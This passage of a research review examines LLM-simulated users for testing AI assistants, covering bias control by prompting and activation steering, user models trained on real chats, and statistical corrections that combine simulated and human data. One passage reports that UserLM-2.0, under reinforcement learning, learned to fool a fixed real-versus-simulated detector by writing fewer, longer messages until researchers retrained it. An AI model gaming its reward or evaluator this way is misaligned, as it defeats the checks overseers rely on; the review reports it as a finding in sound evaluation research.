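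The study also found that models exaggerate hand-written instructions about behaviour, which Zhu and colleagues call directive amplification. Some τ-bench customer scenarios contain instructions such as "You are extremely distraught". Llama 3 70B responded with stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now." GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with these instructions and 514 without them. The same test can therefore be much harder with one simulator than with another. When the researchers removed the instructions from the shop tasks, the assistant's success rate rose from 60.5% to 77.2% with GPT-4o as the customer, but only from 49.1% to 50.9% with GPT-5-mini.

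Telling a model to have a strong confirmation bias could easily cause the same problem. A command only names a habit, so quoted examples help by showing how strong it is. To simulate an anchored buyer, a designer could include what real buyers wrote after seeing a high price.

Adding real profiles to the τ-bench tasks lowered the assistant's average success by 3.2 points on the airline tasks and 3.5 points on the shop tasks. The change ranged from a gain of 7.3 points to a loss of 15.5, depending on the simulator and the type of task. Success should fall if real customers are harder to serve, but the experiment had no real customers to compare with. Some failures were caused by the simulator. In one task, the customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but a simulated customer with a hesitant profile agreed to cancel on the first attempt. A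 hesitant person who wanted the refund might have held out.

Profiles like these can represent only people who appear in the data, and WildChat's users are mostly young and educated. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) instead learns a compact numerical representation of users from their conversations and can use it to generate new users and write commands for them. This could produce a more varied population, but the new users would still resemble the people in the training data.

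### Setting the strength of a bias

Giving a simulated user a persona does not reliably control how biased it is. In *CoBRA*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2025) gave four models the same description of a man and changed only his job, from shopkeeper to economics professor. They expected framing to affect the economist less, but this happened with only one model, and with DeepSeek-V3 it affected the economist more.

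CoBRA lets a designer set the strength of a bias directly, in four steps:

1. The designer chooses a target, such as a framing effect of 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4.
2. The model answers multiple-choice questions adapted from a classic experiment. Each question has five options, ranked from most to least biased.
3. CoBRA calculates the model's bias from the probability of each option.
4. If the result misses the target, CoBRA adjusts the model and measures again.

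For one question, the score is

score = Σ (4 − j) × P(option j),

where j runs from 0 for the most biased option to 4 for the least biased. If a model chooses the five options 40%, 30%, 20%, 5% and 5% of the time, its score is 1.6 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.05 + 0 = 2.95. The average over all versions of the question is the Cognitive Bias Index.

CoBRA can adjust a model's bias in three places. The simplest is the prompt, which tells the model to show the bias at, say, 60% and defines 0% and 100%.

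The second method changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. CoBRA records them for the same scenarios under prompts that encourage the bias, discourage it or don't mention it. The differences between these recordings reveal a direction, v, associated with the bias. While the model writes, CoBRA adds a multiple of v to the activations h:

h′ = h + λv.

The third method trains one copy of the model on biased answers and another on unbiased ones, then adds a multiple of the difference between their weights to the original model. With either of these methods, λ sets the strength of the bias, and CoBRA finds the value of λ that produces the target index.

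The controls usually work in the intended order, so a higher setting gives a higher index. Across four open-weight models and eight tests, the average rank correlation between the setting and the index was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on the method. The prompt covered the widest range but produced more sudden jumps. All the methods did worse on Wason's card task, one of the two tests of confirmation bias, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.75. (In this task, one chooses which cards to turn over to test a rule.)

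Controlling the average bias of simulated users does not control how much the bias varies among them. Liu and colleagues applied the same framing controls to 10 different personas and got almost identical results, with a standard deviation below 5% of the mean (less than 0.13 points at an index of 2.6). They take this as evidence that the control is reliable, but it means that a persona who should resist framing is affected about as much as one who should be susceptible to it.

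The index also hides differences in how often a bias appears. A simulated user who always picks the middle option and one who picks the two extremes equally often both score 2.

A designer could restore the spread by giving each simulated user a separate target, drawn from human results. But those results would have to come from people answering CoBRA's own questions, because the published experiments used different ones. In the original framing experiment, each participant saw the outcomes described either as lives saved or as lives lost. CoBRA's version shows both descriptions at once, with one programme that saves 200 of 600 people and another in which 400 die, and asks which is better. The two outcomes are the same, so someone who notices this may have no preference. A designer therefore can't tell from the framing effect in the original experiment whether people would score 1 or 3 on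 this question.

Using a single setting for confirmation bias is also a problem because CoBRA's two tests of it, choosing cards and judging articles about the death penalty, involve biases that are only weakly related in people. CoBRA also tests deference to authority and following the majority, but not anchoring or selective reporting. Liu and colleagues did not try setting two biases at once.

### Steering away from the assistant's manner

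Simulated users may also need to be steered away from an assistant's habits. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* looks for these habits in the activations of Qwen 3.5 9B. The model read 720 real conversations and reflected on each one twice, first as the user and then as the assistant. Subtracting the average assistant activation from the average user activation gives a direction associated with the user's role. Much of the subject matter cancels out because both reflections concern the same conversation. Researchers can add the direction to the activations while the model writes, as CoBRA does with a direction for a bias.

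Steering made the model's requests shorter and more casual. At the best-performing layer, it raised a judge's rating of how user-like the requests were from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5. But the same steering worked unevenly when the model played a confused student working with a maths tutor.

| Share of student messages that | Real students | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
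| Showed a misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Contained a mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Asked a clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Steering brought misunderstandings close to the human level, but it made doubt and mistakes far too common and barely reduced the number of excess questions. No single steering strength could have matched human levels for all four behaviours. Strong steering also weakened the personal habits described in each student's profile, so it probably makes simulated users more alike.

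Similarly, steering affected whether simulated users left a conversation more than it improved their timing. In 735 real conversations, the model had to predict when the user would stop. With the strongest steering, it predicted an exit in 67% of conversations, up from 48%, but it found the right moment only 4.4% of the time, the same as without steering.

The user-role signal weakened as conversations went on, with every type of profile. This suggests that simulated users gradually go back to behaving like an assistant, so a simulator that is convincing in its first message may be less so by its tenth. But the signal is a poor guide to which prompt is best. It was weaker with detailed writing-style profiles than with no profile, even though those profiles made simulated users more like real ones in Zhu and colleagues' test.

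*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* steers simulated customers along a separate direction for each trait, such as impatience or incoherence. These customers lowered the performance of leading assistants by an average of 4% to 20%. The method is useful for stress tests, but the drop in performance doesn't show that real impatient customers behave like the simulated ones.

### Training a model to be the user

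A more thorough solution is to train a model on the user's side of real conversations. *Flipping the Dialogue* did this with 343,951 WildChat conversations, producing UserLM-8b. GPT-4o summarised what the user wanted in each conversation. UserLM-8b then learned to write the user's messages from that summary and the conversation so far, and to produce an end marker where the real user had stopped.

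Preference training tends to make a model's answers less varied. This is one argument for starting from a base model, which has learned from text but has not been trained as an assistant. The study compared base and assistant models as starting points using perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely words. On users' messages from a second collection of conversations, a user model trained from an assistant version of Llama had a perplexity of 27.3, while the one trained from the base version had at most 14.9.

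The evidence supports base models as a starting point for simulated users, but a base model isn't a good simulator without further training. Given the same summaries, the base version of Llama without that training predicted these messages slightly worse than the assistant version did, with a perplexity of 40.9 against 36.3.

UserLM-8b also stays in the user's role better than a prompted assistant does. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b. This is encouraging for simulating people who don't know something, though UserLM-8b may also have answered less often because it is a small model.

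GPT-4o scored 57.4% on maths and programming tasks when UserLM-8b played the user, and 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o did. The study presents the lower score as more realistic, but no real users attempted the same tasks. UserLM-8b also often added demands that weren't in the task, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Real users change their requests too, but an invented demand can lead an assistant to write a program that fails the original test.

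Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this wandering in the newest version, UserLM-2.0, described in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. They trained it first on real conversations and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for conveying every detail of its task, ending the conversation only after it had done so, and fooling a detector trained to tell real users from simulated ones.

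When the detector stayed fixed, the simulator learned to evade it by writing fewer but longer messages, so the researchers retrained the detector every 25 steps. They counted a finished conversation as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the task, passed basic quality checks and went undetected by at least one of three detectors.

| Simulator | Task details conveyed | Fooled at least one detector | Valid conversations |
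|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

Gul and colleagues found that UserLM-2.0 also came closest to the pace at which real users give information. Real users conveyed 56% of their task in the first message, while two prompted models conveyed 70% to 77%. But UserLM-2.0's share of valid conversations fell from 91% for tasks with one detail to 13% for tasks with seven, while the share for real users stayed above 65%.

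Reinforcement learning may have made the simulator's writing easier to recognise. A detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average 9.4% chance of being real. The version before reinforcement learning averaged 25.3% with a detector trained on that version. The pass rate in the table can still be higher because a conversation has to get past only one detector.

Both user models are poorly suited to simulating selective reporting. Their task descriptions come from what users wrote, so a user who hid a fact looks the same in the training data as one who never knew it. UserLM-2.0 is also rewarded for revealing everything in its description. If that description included the man's promise to cover any damage to his car, the model would probably mention it. To learn what people leave out, a simulator would need data from people who were given a known set of facts and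 chose which ones to tell.

Training simulators on real messages still has practical value. Suh and colleagues had already found that people preferred an assistant trained with such a simulator. On an automatic benchmark, the untrained assistant met 51.1% of the requirements. This rose to 53.6% after training with a basic role-playing simulator, to 57% or 58% with real opening messages or personas added, and to 61.5% with the simulator that had learned from real users. That simulator's advantage over the basic one was largest in creative writing and not significant in maths or coding, so a better simulator may matter most when success depends on what the user wants.

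### Training on the results of experiments

Ordinary chat logs rarely show how a person would have answered under a different condition. Experiments show how a group's answers differ between conditions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 people in 210 American experiments. They trained two models to predict each person's answer from their demographics, the experimental condition and the question.

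Training used 170 of the experiments, and testing used the other 40. For Qwen2.5-14B, training reduced the average Wasserstein distance from people's answers from 0.205 to 0.151, on scales running from 0 to 1. Guessing evenly across the scale gave 0.203, so before training the model was no better than guessing. Random resamples of the human data had an average distance of 0.125 from the full data. If that is taken as the lowest distance a model could achieve, training removed about two-thirds of the avoidable error.

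At the same time, the accuracy of individual predictions fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. As with digital twins, typical answers score better on individual accuracy than realistically varied ones. Training the model instead to prefer a person's real answer to someone else's raised individual accuracy to 74.0% but improved the distribution much less. The right method depends on whether the simulator has to represent a population or predict particular people.

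These results concern the level and spread of answers and don't directly test average effects. Suppose an intervention raises everyone's answer from 0.50 to 0.53. A model that predicts 0.50 in both conditions is off by only 0.03 in the second but misses the effect completely. To test a simulator of anchoring or framing, researchers would also need to compare the simulated difference between conditions with the difference in people.

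### Mixing simulators

Different simulators make different mistakes, so a mixture can be more realistic than any one of them. A 2026 comparison of 24 simulators sorted real and simulated conversations into clusters of similar behaviour and measured how far apart the two distributions were. Combining complementary simulators brought the simulated distribution closer to the real one.

Huang's figures on pushback show how mixing models can work. Claude Haiku 4.5 pushed back after challenges less often than real users did, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so far more often. If Haiku played 77% of the users and Opus the other 23%, the simulated users would push back after about 20% of challenges, as real users do, and after 11% of endorsements, which is slightly too often.

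However, these shares come from the same data they are meant to match, so they would need testing on new conversations. A mixture also can't remove an error that all its members share.

### Whether a good fit carries over

*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a simulator can react realistically to an assistant unlike the one it learned from. In the study, 897 people shopped for clothes with an AI assistant, producing 4,146 conversations. The researchers randomly assigned about 80% of the shopping tasks to a helpful assistant and the rest to a bad one, without telling participants. The bad assistant misread requests, dwelt on trivial details and had a worse search tool. After each task, participants rated how they had felt at each turn. Average frustration rose from 0.06 with the good assistant to 0.16 with the bad one, and satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

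To check a simulator, researchers train it only on conversations with the good assistant, have it talk to the bad one, and compare its reactions with those of real people who talked to the bad assistant. Meshi and colleagues compared a prompted simulator, one that received three similar real conversations at each turn, and one trained on the real conversations.

Meshi and Goldman (2026) report in a summary of the results, also called *ConvApparel*, that the prompted simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant. The other two simulators became noticeably more frustrated and rejected more suggestions, although they had seen no examples of people using that assistant. A detector still identified nearly all the simulated conversations, including those from the trained simulator, so reacting like a human is partly separate from sounding like one.

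This is good evidence that sensitivity can carry over to a worse assistant. The change was fairly modest, though, because the task stayed the same and even the good assistant sometimes frustrated people. The simulators had probably seen some irritated replies and only needed to produce them more often. Similar examples didn't teach Huang's simulator when to disagree, so this success may not extend to people defending a belief. The judge model also exaggerated the difference in people's feelings between the two assistants, so a fair comparison has to use the same judge for real and simulated users.

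Kolluri and colleagues show how the benefit of training shrinks as the test moves further from the training data. For their Llama model, training reduced the distance from people's answers by:

- 65% for new conditions in experiments it had already seen
- 44% for new questions in experiments it had already seen
- 30% for completely new experiments.

They suggest that the model does well on new conditions because it learns how conditions change people's answers. A simpler explanation is that most experimental effects are small, so a model trained on people's answers to a question in one condition can mostly repeat those answers in another and still come close.

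For biases, the evidence is only about transfer between tests of the same bias. When Liu and colleagues tuned CoBRA's framing control on questions about insurance and investment, stronger settings also produced stronger framing effects in the question about the disease outbreak. The settings stayed in almost the same order of strength, but a setting that matches people on insurance may not match them on the outbreak. CoBRA's setting for following the majority also affected free writing. Simulated users with higher settings wrote more negative posts after reading other people's negative posts. This experiment also had no human participants to show how strong the effect should be.

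None of these studies shows that fitting one bias improves another. In the tutoring test, steering brought one behaviour close to the human level but pushed two others further from it. A designer who tunes a simulator's anchoring should therefore also check how often it argues, what it reveals and whether it still follows its persona. A useful test would tune anchoring on the prices of familiar goods and then, without further tuning, compare the simulator with people on unfamiliar goods and on a confirmation-bias task.

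## Correcting simulated results with human data

Researchers can get a sound estimate from an imperfect simulator if they also test some real people. They measure the simulator's error against the human results and correct for it with a simple formula. The simulator then only makes the human study more precise, and the gain in precision depends on how well it predicts which people will differ from the average.

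### The basic correction

Suppose a company wants to know how often its assistant fails anchored buyers. It tests the assistant with 200 real customers, and the assistant fails 20% of them. The company then builds a simulated user from each customer's profile, and the assistant fails 30% of them. It also builds 5,000 more simulated users from other customers' profiles, and the assistant fails 34% of them.

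The simulator clearly overstates failures, but the gap between its two results is still useful. The 200 customers seem slightly easier to serve than customers in general, so 20% is probably a little low. The corrected estimate is

estimate = Ȳ + λ (S̄_large − S̄_matched),

where Ȳ is the mean for the real people, S̄_matched is the mean for their simulated counterparts, S̄_large is the mean for the large simulated sample, and λ is the weight on the simulator. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate is 20% + 0.5 × (34% − 30%) = 22%.

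For any fixed weight, this estimate is right on average, no matter how inaccurate the simulator is. Both simulated samples represent the same population, so their means differ only by chance, and any error they share cancels out.

The weight does affect precision. *PPI++* (2023) added it to an earlier method called prediction-powered inference. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of the estimate as

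Var = σ_Y²/n + λ²σ_S² (1/n + 1/N) − 2λ Cov(Y, S)/n.

Here n is the number of real people and N the size of the large simulated sample. σ_Y² and σ_S² are the variances of the human and simulated results, and Cov(Y, S) is the covariance between people's results and those of their counterparts. If N is very large, the 1/N term disappears, and the variance is lowest when

λ = Cov(Y, S) / σ_S².

Substituting this weight gives

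Var = (σ_Y²/n)(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between people and their counterparts. The simulator therefore makes n people worth n / (1 − ρ²) people. For a study of 200 people, this gives:

| Correlation | Worth, with a very large simulated sample | Worth, with 1,000 simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 people | 207 people |
| 0.5 | 267 people | 253 people |
| 0.7 | 392 people | 338 people |
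| 0.9 | 1,053 people | 615 people |

A correlation of 0.2, about what the full digital twins achieved, adds the equivalent of only eight people.

These figures assume that researchers know the best weight. In practice, they have to estimate it from the same small human sample, and *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can add more error than the simulator removes. For normally distributed data, the correction helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.07 for 200 people but 0.24 for 20 people, so a simulator with a correlation of 0.2 would make the smaller study less precise. Using one half of the people to choose the weight for the other half avoids overstating the precision of the results, but it raises the thresholds to about 0.10 and 0.35.

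A simulator that gives the same answer for every persona can't help, because its answers don't correlate with people's. Random variation in a simulated user's behaviour also lowers the correlation, so averaging several runs for each persona improves the correction, even though those averages vary less than real people's answers do.

### Experiments that combine people and simulated users

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, apply this method to social science experiments. They treat human responses as the gold standard and model predictions as additional observations that may be informative. Their power analysis helps researchers decide how to split a budget between the two.

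The gains so far have been modest. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone would have been, which implies a correlation of about 0.35 between predicted and human decisions. Another project, with 100 human responses to each of two large surveys, gained up to 14%.

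Researchers can estimate an average effect, such as that of a high anchor, by correcting the mean in each condition and subtracting one from the other. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) also describes a version that predicts each person's answer in both conditions. A persona that names a high price after one anchor will usually name a high price after the other, so subtracting one prediction from the other cancels much of the variation between personas.

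Their worked example uses artificial data with a true effect of 0.3. Data from 200 people alone gave an estimate of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.133. Adding 1,000 simulated people changed the estimate to 0.18 and cut the standard error to 0.096, about the same standard error as 380 people alone would give. However, the artificial predictions correlated with people's answers at about 0.77 in one condition and 0.64 in the other, far above the correlations for the digital twins.

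Even with predictions this good, most of the budget should go to recruiting people. In the same example, a person costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. The best way to spend $5,000 is to recruit 970 people, which takes about 97% of the budget, and simulate 7,500. This gives a standard error of 0.043, compared with 0.060 for recruiting 1,000 people and simulating none.

If each person completes both conditions, the relevant correlation is between a person's change and the simulated change. Chen and colleagues point out that this can differ substantially from the correlation within either condition. A simulator given information about how much a buyer usually spends might predict their price quite well after either anchor, yet be unable to predict how far the anchor moves that price. People's susceptibility to anchoring is barely stable from one question to another, so the correlation between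 changes will probably be low.

### What the correction assumes

The most important assumption is that the human sample represents the target users. If the 200 people came from a paid online panel, and the assistant fails 40% of the company's customers, the formula would still give about 20%. A larger simulated sample would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. Researchers can reweight an unrepresentative sample if they know how it differs from the target population, but this is hard for users who rarely join studies, such as people in a crisis.

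The company also has to build both simulated samples in the same way. If the 200 matched personas contained more detail than the other 5,000, the simulator's error might differ between the two samples and not cancel out. The simulator also can't have learned from the human results used to correct it. A developer who tunes the prompt until the simulator's answers match those of these 200 people needs a fresh human sample for the correction. In an experiment, researchers have to assign both people and simulated users to conditions at random.

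### When corrected results count as evidence

Hullman and colleagues distinguish correction from the more common practice of showing that a simulator resembles people on one task and then using it without human data on another. They accept this practice for exploratory work, such as choosing which of many designs to test with people, but not for confirming a hypothesis, because a simulator that resembles people on one task may still make systematic errors on the next.

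Even highly accurate labels can produce misleading confidence intervals. In one cited test, a model's labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the model's errors are related to what the researchers are studying.

Simulated answers could replace human ones without correction under two conditions. The model must not have seen the scenarios in training, and replacing people's answers with the model's must not change the averages that determine the estimate. Researchers can hardly establish the second condition without the human data that the simulation was supposed to replace. The correction requires neither condition, so a corrected result can count as confirmatory evidence if the correction's assumptions hold.

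Exploratory use also carries risk. Some models produced significant results for up to 83% of effects that had not been significant in people. A company that used such a model to choose between designs might devote much of its human testing to effects that don't exist.

Hullman and colleagues point out that correction is also open to the objection that researchers might as well use the human data alone, and this objection is strong at a correlation of 0.2. Correction is more worthwhile when each human conversation is expensive and even a 10% gain in precision would matter.

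A cheaper option would be to learn the relationship between simulated and human answers once, then reuse it for new experiments. This depends on the assumption, which Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* calls surrogacy, that the prediction captures everything about the treatment that affects people's responses. For example, suppose a group of buyers shown a low anchor and a similar group shown a high one both have a predicted price of $200. If the real averages are $190 and $230, the predictions have missed part of the anchor's effect, and a formula that uses only the prediction will miss it too.

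### Why realistic answers are not enough

Developers might hope to avoid testing effects by checking that simulated answers look like people's in each condition. But the error in an effect is the difference between two errors:

error in effect = error with treatment − error without treatment.

The anchoring effect is the difference between people's estimates after a high anchor and after a low one, so a simulator whose estimates are $50 too high in both conditions still gets the effect right. A simulator that is $10 too high after the high anchor and $10 too low after the low one looks more realistic but overstates the effect by $20.

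Li and Ji found that more realistic individual answers did not reliably come with more accurate estimates of effects. Across countries, models and prompts, the correlation between the error in individual answers and the error in the estimated effects was 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, only three of the 10 countries with the most realistic answers were also among the 10 with the most accurate effects.

The most realistic prompt showed the model the real answers of six similar people, but it made most of the estimated effects less accurate. With Claude 3 Haiku, it raised the error in the estimated effects on an environmental task from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which told the model to reason from a person's values and beliefs, reduced the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. A developer who chose prompts only for their realism would not have consistently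 picked this second prompt.

The correlation of 0.10 probably understates the true relationship. The experiment averaged only about 80 people per condition in each country, so the measured human effects were noisy. But that noise can't explain why changing the prompt made the error five times as large.

The models also connected attitudes and actions too closely. The correlation between belief in climate change and effort on the environmental task was 0.11 for people, 0.39 for GPT-4o-mini, and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini when it reasoned from values and beliefs. If current models do the same in conversation, simulated users will act too often on opinions that an assistant has persuaded them to adopt. All three models tested were small and are now old, so the finding needs retesting.

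Li and Ji recommend comparing simulated effects with real ones wherever an experiment exists, and otherwise calibrating against similar experiments or a small pilot. If neither is possible, researchers can check whether simulated answers change sensibly when a message's content changes, but passing that check doesn't show that the simulated effect is the right size.

### Disagreement between simulators as a warning sign

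Measuring disagreement between simulators requires no human data, so it would be a convenient way to spot bad estimates. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi tested this with six models, 60 survey questions and 12 countries. The models estimated what share of a country would choose each answer. Zerhoudi counted an average estimate as valid if it was within 10 percentage points of the real share, and applied the same standard to the differences between pairs of countries.

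The probability that an invalid estimate showed more disagreement than a valid one was 0.71 for shares in a single country and 0.87 for differences between countries. A probability of 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

Errors that the simulators share explain much of this gap. If all six models overstate support for a policy by 15 points in every country, they give the same wrong answer. When researchers subtract one country's result from another's, the 15 points cancel, and more of the remaining error differs between models. About 65% of the variance in shared errors came from errors that were constant across countries.

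Human data can reveal errors that disagreement between models misses. Zerhoudi measured the average error for each answer in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for five others. This reduced the average error in those five countries from 19.4 to 12.9 points, while the disagreement between models stayed the same. Corrections based on unrelated questions made the estimates worse. This suggests that human results from some groups can improve estimates for others, at least on the same question.

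Disagreement alone is a weak filter for invalid differences between countries. The data were too imprecise to show whether about half of the differences were valid. Of those that could be judged, 63.7% were invalid. After Zerhoudi set aside the 20% with the most disagreement for human testing, 54.8% of the rest were still invalid.

The same cancellation could help when comparing two assistants, but only if the simulators make similar errors with both. Zerhoudi's main analysis used survey answers, so it's unclear how well disagreement works as a warning sign in conversations.

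### What human data can identify a bias

Researchers also need the right kind of human data, because a biased and an unbiased user can make the same choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen in a simple model of a user learning from experience.

In the model, a user repeatedly chooses between several options, such as sleep remedies that each work on a certain share of nights. Before each choice, the user imagines a plausible success rate for every remedy, based on their current beliefs, and picks the remedy with the highest rate. They then update their beliefs correctly, but from the outcome as they perceived it. An observer sees only the user's choices.

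The proof concerns static bias, in which misperception doesn't depend on what the user believes. Let u be the share of successes that the user perceives as successes, and v the share of failures that they also perceive as successes. If a remedy works with probability μ, the user perceives success with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

A user who recognises every success but also sees half of all failures as successes will perceive a remedy that works on 40% of nights as working on 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%. An unbiased user whose remedy works on 70% of nights perceives success just as often. If the two users also perceive equal success rates for their other remedies and start with the same beliefs, their choices will always follow the same probabilities, so more data doesn't help tell them apart. In simulations with histories of up to 800 choices, classifiers identified the biased user only 50%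 of the time.

This result applies only to an observer who doesn't know how well the remedies work. In the same simulations, an observer who could see the real outcomes learned to tell the users apart. Evaluators usually write the scenarios and know the truth, so they can avoid the problem by recording both the evidence each user saw and the choice that user made.

Confirmation bias differs from static bias because it depends on what the user already believes. In the model, a user who is confident in a remedy discounts more of its failures. The chance that a failure registers as one is at most

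C(1 − belief)^p,

where C and p set the strength of the bias. With C = 1 and p = 2, the values in one of the simulations, a user who expects a remedy to work half the time notices a quarter of its failures. A user who expects it to work 90% of the time notices 1%. Such a user can stay with an inferior remedy forever.

An observer can expose this bias by making the user's favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user will lose faith in the option and switch, while a sufficiently confident biased user will barely change their opinion of it and keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that enough forced failures can separate the two as reliably as the observer likes. In their simulations, 16 were enough to separate them almost completely.

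The simulated bias was extreme, however. At the starting belief, the user registered only about one failure in 3,600. The test also detected much weaker biases, but some were too weak to detect within 600 rounds. Biechy and colleagues did not test people. They acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users and argue that researchers should never fabricate outcomes.

Forced failures can't expose every static bias. Suppose a user recognizes every failure but mistakes half of all successes for failures. A remedy that works on 80% of nights then seems to work on 40%, just as it would to an unbiased user whose remedy works on 40%. Both users recognize a forced failure as a failure, so they react in the same way. The proof that interventions identify bias therefore covers only belief-dependent bias. It remains open which interventions would identify a static bias that makes some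 failures look like successes, and whether choices alone could reveal a belief-dependent bias.

The same problem affects simulators trained on chat logs. One simulator might model a user as discounting contrary evidence, while another models the user as having had better experiences. Both could fit the same logs but predict very different reactions when an assistant presents new evidence.

### A protocol for validating a biased-user evaluation

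Suppose researchers want to know whether fewer users still hold a false belief after using assistant B than after using assistant A. They could ask people to choose between two fictional fertilisers, one organic and one synthetic, while one of the assistants finds and explains results from test plots. The researchers set each fertiliser's true success rate and draw the results from those rates, so they know the right choice without faking any evidence.

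1. Before collecting data, define the target users, the main result and the largest acceptable simulator error. Here the main result is the difference between the assistants in how many users stick with an inferior favourite, and the acceptable error might be 10 percentage points. Preregister these together with the simulator's model, prompts and settings.
2. Write a large set of similar scenarios, with different products and wording, and pick at random the ones that people will complete. Hullman and colleagues describe how this lets researchers estimate a simulator's accuracy over the whole set, even if the model has memorised some of it.
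3. Recruit people from the assistant's actual users. Ask which fertiliser they expect to work better and how sure they are. Then randomly assign them an assistant, and separately decide at random whether their favourite is really the better or the worse one.
4. During the conversation, record what each person asks for, which results they see, how their confidence changes and what they finally choose. Pay a bonus for the right choice.
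5. Build a simulated user for each person from their profile, their initial favourite and their confidence, but none of their later answers. Give it the same assistant and the same true success rates. Build a much larger simulated sample in the same way, from other users who answered the opening questions.
6. Compare people and simulated users on how often they keep an inferior favourite, how far contrary results lower their confidence, how much individuals differ, and how their reactions change when the assistant disagrees. Also check whether people who start out more confident discount more of the contrary results, as belief-dependent bias would predict, and whether simulated users do the same.
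7. Calculate the simulator's error on the main result, with a 95% confidence interval. As in Zerhoudi's test, the simulator passes if the whole interval lies within the margin and fails if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise the result is undecided. If about 30% of users keep an inferior favourite, a 10-point margin requires at least 160 such users per assistant, or about 320 recruits, because only half will have an inferior favourite. A 5-point margin requires four times as many.
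8. Report the human, simulated and corrected estimates together. The corrected estimate is still usable if the simulator fails, as long as the correction's own assumptions hold.
9. Repeat the comparison with new people whenever the simulator, the assistant or the user population changes substantially. A new assistant might present contrary evidence in a way that people ignore and simulated users accept, and the old human data wouldn't show it.
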